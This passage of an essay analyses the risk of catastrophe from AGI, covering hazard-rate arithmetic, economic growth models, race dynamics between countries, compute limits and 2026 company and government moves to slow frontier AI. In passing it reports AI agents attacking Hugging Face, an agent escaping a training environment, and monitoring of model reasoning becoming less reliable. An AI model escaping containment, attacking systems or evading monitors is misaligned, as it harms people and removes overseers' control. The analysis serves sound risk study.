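Six holders would be best, and much safer than either one or a hundred. But a risk of 1.3 percent a year adds up to more than 70 percent over a century, so even with six holders society would be at high risk. If audits, safeguards and oversight made both dangers ten times less likely, the risk with six holders would fall to about 0.13 percent a year, or 12 percent over a century. With these numbers, making each holder safer matters more than getting the number of holders exactly right.

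Such oversight might not last. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking power. They hope that some safeguards, such as contract terms built into the software, would be hard for one person to remove. They also hope that leaders who never see a clear opportunity for a coup may never consider one. Several holders of AGI might also collude, or compete so hard that each becomes more careless. The calculation above leaves out both possibilities.

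Staged access, as in Project Glasswing, only delays misuse by outsiders unless governments also stop others from publishing equally capable models. Stopping them would require the stricter controls that a middle course is supposed to avoid.

Neither proposal does much to stop ordinary people from losing leverage. Six well-audited companies could replace a country's workers just as thoroughly as one. Carvalho recommends strong competition policy and changes to political institutions, so that the benefits of AI reach most people. Workers and voters would need to win those changes while employers and governments still depend on them.

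## If the danger persists, is catastrophe only a matter of time?

If the yearly chance of catastrophe never falls, a catastrophe will eventually happen, however small that chance is, but if it falls fast enough, society may never suffer one. So the claim that disaster must come "sooner or later" depends on whether anything would lower that chance once AGI exists. The main candidates are greater wisdom, greater wealth and AGI itself.

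### The arithmetic of survival

To survive a century, society has to survive every year of it. If the hazard rate is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of getting through *n* years is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

The table applies this formula to some invented hazard rates.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives forever |
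|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 5% for 15 years, then 0.01% | 46% | 42% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |

Society has a chance of never having a catastrophe only if the sum of the yearly hazards stays below some fixed limit, however many years are counted. The same condition applies to Stix and colleagues' repeated rolls of the dice. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years. The first decade then adds 10 percent to the total, the second 5 percent and the third 2.5 percent. The total never exceeds 20 percent, which leaves about an 82 percent chance of never having a catastrophe.

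If the rate falls towards zero too slowly, catastrophe is still certain eventually, as in the last row of the table, where the total grows without limit. But in that row the chance of having had a catastrophe would not reach 50 percent for about 10^30 years, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old, so eventual certainty can have no practical importance. A finite total can also be very bad. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent within a year and a half.

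Uncertainty about the annual risk of catastrophe also affects the chance of long-term survival, as it did for attacks by small groups. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving forever is 50 percent, and each decade without a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is zero.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations across the universe gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what he called the time of perils, while others perish. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The term covers extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but not disasters from which survivors could recover. Like Sagan, Ord thinks the problem is too little wisdom rather than too much technology,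 and hopes humanity will mature in time.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe in a time of perils need risk to fall steeply and stay low, and haven't shown that it will. The dangerous period has to be short. If the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries, but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. The risk afterwards also has to be very low. With two dangerous centuries ahead, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 extra centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.01 percent a century, but only 1.6 if it is 1 percent.

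He sets the standard this high because he is asking whether reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. A lower standard is enough for asking only whether civilisation will last another thousand years, since a later risk of 1 percent a century would give it a 90 percent chance of doing so.

Thorstad's more general worry applies to either standard. Pessimists usually think risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests risk will keep rising. To avoid this conclusion, pessimists have to explain why people will soon get much better at managing dangerous technology.

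Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to do this. If humanity became more united, and a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so perhaps 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of 20. This argument seems to underrate unity, because rivalry between states causes some of the danger directly. Two countries that stopped racing each other to build weapons would be safer even if neither spent any more on safety.

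Settling other planets wouldn't help much either. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably follow people to Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many centuries away at best.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

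### Would a richer society make itself safe?

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, offer an economic reason to expect risk to fall in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their main model, technology determines the most that people could consume, *A*. Society actually consumes a fraction *x* of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. With *k* as a constant, the hazard rate is

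*k* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*.

Here *α* measures how much more dangerous technology gets as it advances, and *β* measures how much safety society gets by consuming less. A planner chooses *x* at every moment to best balance consumption today against the survival of everything that comes later.

While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so at some point the planner starts giving up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

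Long-run survival in the model depends on several conditions:

- Society must be able to afford safety. If it kept consumption level and spent all the gains from new technology on safety, the hazard would have to fall. This requires *β* to be greater than *α*.
- Extra consumption must lose its value fairly quickly as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called *γ*, which must be greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the hazard ends up falling in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, and catastrophe is certain, as in the last row of the table above.
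- Technology must keep advancing fast enough to pay for ever more safety.
- The planner must choose well.

Standard estimates of *γ* in macroeconomics are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in a simulation. They assume that technology grows by 2 percent a year and that the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. With these values, the hazard rises for about another 25 years before it starts to fall, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose today's hazard instead of calculating it. Their formula implies that the hazard eventually halves only about every 170 years.

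### Does it follow that faster is safer?

In this model, faster growth reduces the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to protect itself. Stopping growth would keep the hazard above zero forever, which would make catastrophe certain. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

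That goes well beyond what the model supports. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways the rich society in their model makes itself safe. Their result is about speeding up all technology together, while AI companies are speeding up AI in particular.

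They give an example in which faster technological growth is fatal. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard at time *t* is proportional to *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazards add up to a finite total and society may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AGI could bring something like the second case because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, it may speed up invention much more than it speeds up laws and institutions.

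The argument against stopping is also weaker for people who care about the next thousand years rather than all of time. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, society would take nearly 1,400 years to reach a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the figure in the AI Futures Project's example. A society that stopped would still face catastrophe eventually, but for many centuries it would be much safer than one that went quickly through a transition that dangerous. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggested that the case for speed probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough.

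A newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be finite if doing many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, in which case growing any faster makes society less safe.

### Who is the planner?

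The condition that the planner chooses well may be the hardest to meet, because nobody is in charge of the world's safety. Thorstad points out that a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each country would rather leave it to the others. Politicians facing an election have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and spending that also serves other purposes, but they accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

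Wealth may not reduce risks that come from competition. A critic in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". This objection seems particularly serious for AGI, because the companies building it are among the richest in the world and still worry about falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical problems.

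Some of Thorstad's other objections concern that earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone. It treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. The 2024 model makes technology itself dangerous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers those objections. But Thorstad also pointed out that safety technology can create new dangers. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. If much of what society buys for safety creates such dangers, *β* may be too small for the hazard to fall.

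*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the Kuznets result was meant for an economy that humans still control. In the model, wealth makes society safer because people decide how to spend it. If people had handed most decisions to AI systems, or had lost their political influence to the systems' owners, a much richer economy might not make them any safer.

### How much danger is worth accepting?

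The Stanford economist Charles Jones is more interested in how much risk people should accept in return for growth than in how to minimise it. In the simplest model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction (an invented figure), and people can safely stop using it at any time.

Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. People in the United States now value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume roughly $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. This ratio rises as they get richer, and *γ* determines how quickly.

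| *γ* | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use AI at all in any of these cases.

Even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk of extinction if extra consumption quickly loses its value. Jones finds that people should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most about 7 percent to get it if *γ* is 2, and at most 2.6 percent if *γ* is 3. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to between 25 and 30 percent. Longer lives give people more of what extinction would take away, so the benefit doesn't shrink as they get richer.

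Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that a society with a high *γ* should become more cautious as it gets richer, but their models differ on whether stopping would remove the danger. In Jones's model, the danger comes from using AI and disappears when people stop using it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the technology people already have stays dangerous, so they remain exposed indefinitely even if they stop developing more. AGI could fit either model. A company could switch off an AGI that ran only in its own data centres, but nobody could recall one whose weights the public had downloaded. Jones's model leaves out research that would make AI safer, though he notes that waiting for such research might be best.

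### Could AGI itself end the danger?

AGI could lower the hazard by producing better defences, such as software with very few flaws or vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. It could also help researchers make AI safer. Gan models safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI system. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the 75 percent risk at full speed falls to 8 percent if a company spends about a year on safety research before resuming development, and keeps putting its spare computing power into safety after that.

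The scenario shows that the hazard could fall a long way within a few years, but Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. The results also depend heavily on whether methods developed for today's models keep working on stronger ones. The 8 percent covers only the period until AI can outperform top human experts at virtually everything. Any risk that remains after that would continue to add up.

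Ending the danger for good would require keeping the hazard low for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make this technically possible. People could write down an institution's goals in detail, store them in many places, and build AI systems to carry them out. Human institutions change because leaders die, members disagree and successors reinterpret the rules. AI systems don't have to age, and an institution could check new ones against stored copies of the originals. If the institution were also too powerful for any rival to overthrow, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

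To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution can have only about a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each year. No government has come close to that, but copying makes it more plausible than it sounds. Suppose each copy of the institution's rules has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in any year, and the institution repairs damaged copies every year from intact ones. With three independent copies, like the hospital's backups, the chance of losing all of them in a given year would be one in a million. If the institution added a copy every century, each addition would cut that yearly chance by a factor of 100, and the chance of ever losing the rules would be about 1 in 10,000.

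Long-run survival requires the risk to keep falling in this way, but a fault shared by all the copies could still corrupt them at once. Preserving the text of the rules is also much easier than making sure that AI systems apply them sensibly to situations nobody foresaw.

Lock-in also requires that people have already learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they choose, so it can't explain how society would survive until then. Holden Karnofsky thinks this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he has called his account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest parts of his argument (*Weak point in "most important century"*). *AGI and Lock-in* later made the technical case in much more detail. Even if such an institution is possible, people might not build one, and it might not protect them if they did.

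### New technology could reopen the danger

Even very good defences might not work against the next invention. Suppose each major new technology has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation before anyone can build a defence, like a black ball drawn from Bostrom's urn. After 100 such technologies, the chance of survival is 37 percent, however long they took to invent. If AGI compressed a century of invention into ten years, society would face a century's worth of this risk in those ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when all the risk is of this kind, which Gan calls step hazard, stopping technological development completely is the safest choice.

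The danger could still end if the number of dangerous discoveries were limited. AGI might make them all within a few decades, after which only the risk from using them would remain. The danger could also end if each new technology were less risky than the last, perhaps because AI systems tested inventions in simulations before anyone built them. But nobody knows how many dangerous discoveries are left, and skill at anticipating familiar kinds of danger may not help much with a new one. Shulman's expectation that civilisation could become safe within a few centuries is therefore plausible but far from established.

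A locked-in institution could deal with the problem more directly by deciding which technologies anyone may develop. To do that reliably, it would need authority over every laboratory in the world, and it could become the kind of permanent tyranny Bostrom warns about, which would itself be a catastrophe. An institution that controlled only the most dangerous research would leave people much freer, but it would have to keep working as long as dangerous discoveries remained to be made.

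## Could society decline to build AGI, or to use it where it is dangerous?

The most direct way to avoid the dangers of AGI would be not to build it. Many leading figures in AI treat that as impossible, as Amodei did in January 2026. There are also weaker kinds of restraint. A company could build AGI without releasing it, and hospitals, armies and governments could refuse to put it in charge of anything vital.

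### Why Amodei thought nobody could stop it

Amodei argued in January that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology is worth trillions of dollars a year and has great military value, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

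He did see room for "a slight moderation". Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. But American policymakers had largely rejected even this. He called the situation a trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all.

His reasons partly conflict. If the method is simple and mainly requires computing power, then governments know what they would have to control, and his own proposal depends on controlling it. A chip embargo that could hold China back for years would be a large part of the enforcement mechanism he said was missing. But it would restrict only China, which would have no reason to accept limits that the United States did not. The argument about rivals is the hardest to answer because two countries could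 both believe that AGI is extremely dangerous and still both build it.

### A race that everyone expects to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this argument into a mathematical model. Two identical players, such as the United States and China, are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Tan expects *S* to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

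- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each player would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects to gain overall only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Inside it, both players race even though both expect to end up worse off than if neither had. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, which widens the region.

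In Tan's model, a country can't expect to survive by staying out of the AGI race. Nuclear deterrence was different, because a country in the Cold War could expect to survive if it did not strike first, so a more destructive war gave it more reason to hold back.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment reduces a side's payoff by 10, a catastrophe would reduce each side's payoff by 200, and the AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The side that finishes second gets none of the prize, and if both sides race, each is equally likely to be first.

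| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −60 |
| A races | A: −60, B: −100 | A: −80, B: −80 |

If B races, A should race too, because losing 80 is better than losing 100. With these costs and odds, the suicide region covers every prize between 20 and 220.

However, if B is going to wait, A should also wait, since waiting gives it 0 and racing gives it −60. Tan's comparison of leading with following leaves out this possibility. With these numbers, A should wait if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that B will. If each side's loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, a 2 percent chance would be enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects A's decision unless B is certain to race.

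Tan assumes this, because his model begins with the race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before any race begins. There, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain.

Waiting would still be fragile. If both sides expect AGI to be worth deploying next year, each has a reason to deploy slightly before the other, which gives both a reason to deploy earlier still. Waiting can also fail if one player doubts the danger. A player who thinks AGI has a 95 percent chance of being safe expects to gain 75 by deploying alone, and will race whatever the other side does.

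### What would change the result

Tan proposes, among other remedies, making the leader put up a large deposit and lose it if the AGI is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 80 would make leading no better than following. To make the players as cautious as a planner who cared about both of them, the deposit would have to be 400, twice what each side would lose in the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would help. Nobody could collect the deposit after an extinction, so he would have the leader forfeit it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate.

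Another remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to give the loser 40 percent of it, leading would again be no better than following. Companies could promise this in advance through what Tan calls a windfall clause, which a court could enforce. No court could enforce such a promise against the United States or China, so they would need a treaty, and each would have to trust the other to keep it.

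Inspections could help each country learn what its rival is doing. Tan expects them to calm the race while neither country is close to AGI, but to make the final stage more dangerous. A country that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing.

The race gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. The expected loss from following rises from 100 to 120, so the advantage of leading rises from 40 to 60. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason both sides then have to race. Tan thinks this describes Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who have all justified competing partly by the dangers of leaving AGI to others.

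The model also assumes that dropping out does nothing to make the rival safer. If B no longer felt pressure, it might spend longer on testing. If that raised its chance of safety to 80 percent, A would lose only 40 by following, so it would do better to drop out than to lead. Nobody knows how much a country could slow its rivals by slowing down itself, but Tan's pessimistic result depends on that effect being close to zero.

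### Aguirre's plan

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the case for not building AGI in *Keep The Future Human*. He agrees that the competitors feel unable to stop, but he doubts that any of them can win. In the section *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he points out that a winner would also have to stop everyone else from building AGI. Nuclear-armed rivals who saw this coming would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the project. If no one did, the competitors would probably rush to superintelligence and lose control of it. In Tan's terms, Aguirre thinks the prize is mostly an illusion, so a government that understood its own interests would want the race to end.

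To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre proposes a hard limit on computing power, starting at 10^27 operations in total for any model and 10^20 operations a second when it runs. The chips could help enforce the limit. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. It could also limit which chips connect to each other, or require a licence that expires unless the regulator renews it. Only a few companies would have to cooperate, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then to agree on a way to check that neither is building it.

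A computing limit would probably have to be quite low to prevent AGI as well, so Aguirre relies more on liability for AGI. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Under his proposal, anyone who built a system with all three would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they weren't negligent, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers of systems that lack one of the three would face ordinary liability. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent general adviser is safer if it can't act alone. Aguirre believes such tools could still transform medicine and science.

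The computing limit already looks out of date. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those runs used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's limit would allow.

Aguirre expected something like this, citing a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of ten times as much computing after two and a half years. Regulators could lower the limit, but then they would have many more sites to watch. For example, if chips reach about 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the Horinger data centre would need about a year to perform 10^27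 operations, and a site with a tenth as many chips could perform 10^26 in the same time.

The liability proposal has a different weakness, which is that it comes late. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist writes that models can already operate computers, work with each other and carry out research projects (Pachocki, 2026). If courts decided that such systems combined all three properties, companies would have to withdraw or weaken products that earn tens of billions of dollars. Legislators would have found it easier to discourage the combination before companies and their customers depended on it.

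### Does talk of inevitability help to produce AGI?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that people assume AGI will arrive and then treat its arrival as a constraint on every other policy. They see AGI as one possible outcome, which governments can promote or avoid. Once everyone takes superintelligence for granted, the debate is about how to align it, and people stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them.

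The two-player example shows how such a belief could make itself true. A country that is sure its rival will race has strong reason to race too, while one that sees a 25 percent chance of restraint can reasonably wait. Amodei's January claim that nobody could stop the technology could be self-fulfilling, much like the belief in inevitable doom that he warned against.

Even if governments stopped calling AGI inevitable, they might still be unable to stop it. The profits that companies expect are real, and a country that wrongly assumed its rivals would hold back could suffer badly. Müller and Spielkamp are mainly concerned with the harm that AI already does, and they offer no way to stop a determined government from building AGI. Their argument is stronger against people who use inevitability as a reason not to try to stop it.

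### Uranium, encryption and mirror life

Societies have restrained dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

| Technology | Was there a physical bottleneck? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Nine states have them |
| Strong encryption | No, anyone could copy the software | The US government gave up most of its controls |
| Mirror bacteria | No single material, but years of difficult laboratory work | Many of the scientists involved stopped |

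President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nonproliferation has done better than he feared, though it has taken inspections, diplomacy and conflict, as its critics emphasise. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, add that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas they expect AI and later digital technologies to bring repeated demands for new government powers. Nuclear policy is also a poor precedent for declining to build a technology at all, because the states that most wanted the bomb built it first and then tried to stop others.

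In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read everyone's private messages. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program he had written. Protesters printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The controls failed, and they would have done a lot of harm if they had succeeded.

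The mirror-life case is more encouraging. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. The scientists acted years before anyone could make the bacteria, and no army or large industry was waiting for the result. Aguirre gives the similar example of armed forces, which have themselves chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great".

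Whether AI has a bottleneck like uranium depends on the stage of its development. Kapoor and Narayanan say it has none, because the methods are well known and rivals catch up within months. Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. His comparison largely holds for building a new leading model, which takes enormous numbers of chips, including those that developers use for experiments. But once a model's weights are public, Kapoor and Narayanan are right, because people can copy it as easily as encryption software. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing the development of a new leading model than of containing one whose weights are already public.

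### Not building, not releasing, not deploying

Not building AGI would prevent every danger that comes from having it, but almost every developer able to build it would have to hold back. A single company can decide not to release a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. That gave defenders some time, but OpenAI was selling a model with similar abilities 16 days later. Keeping a model private also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Aguirre adds that after spending a fortune on a system, a company will face enormous pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it.

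Refusing to deploy AI in critical roles is the easiest of the three for one country to do alone. A government that keeps manual controls on its power grid makes the grid safer even if no other country does the same. Rivals can also agree to limit the most dangerous uses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armies will find restraint hardest where AI acts much faster than people, because an army that waits for human approval may lose. Restraint also wouldn't stop a terrorist with an open-weight model, or agents that escaped from a laboratory, so it protects mainly against dependence on AI and careless delegation to it.

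### What companies said and did about slowing down in 2026

The leading companies' stated views have changed a great deal since January, though Anthropic at first moved in the other direction, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development in February. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, with more than 1,000 signatures, cited that decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

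That changed in September, when Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. A week later Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Karpf noted that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but also that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, although other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

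On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Companies that agree to slow down could use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. But in a race like Tan's, each side also needs some reason to believe that the other will wait, and a company that fears a lawsuit may be less willing to give its rivals one.

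On November 22 Pachocki published the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models and proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on that measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely fragments. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared standards were more urgent (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

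Altman and Greg Brockman included this in a broader proposal on November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

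It could still have consequences soon. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had reported in September that one of the company's main monitoring methods, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into that stage and keep building more capable models. One advantage of a perplexity limit over Aguirre's limit on computing is that it would not loosen automatically as training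 became more efficient.

The companies have changed their statements more than their conduct. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller accidents will fail to slow the race. Anthropic has also disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the figures Kaplan published include unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is considerably more capable than the best one Anthropic sells. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether one is happening.

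Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he believed broader measures were also required. In the same essay he says the company is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly speeding up such research is right for the field. Amodei's January argument about rivals therefore still strongly influences the companies. But they have abandoned his conclusion that a substantial slowdown is impossible, and now say they want one, preferably under shared rules.

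### What governments could enforce

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. A law would resolve some of the antitrust objections, since companies would be following the same rules rather than making a private agreement.

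Many American voters would probably support restraint on AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Restraint is probably less popular in Asia and Latin America. A 32-country Ipsos survey found that people there were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. These polls don't measure how much people would give up for slower progress.

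The European Union already has some of the necessary powers. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. By October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. The law also exempts military AI. Aguirre criticises it for restricting what companies may deploy in Europe without preventing them from developing AGI or superintelligence.
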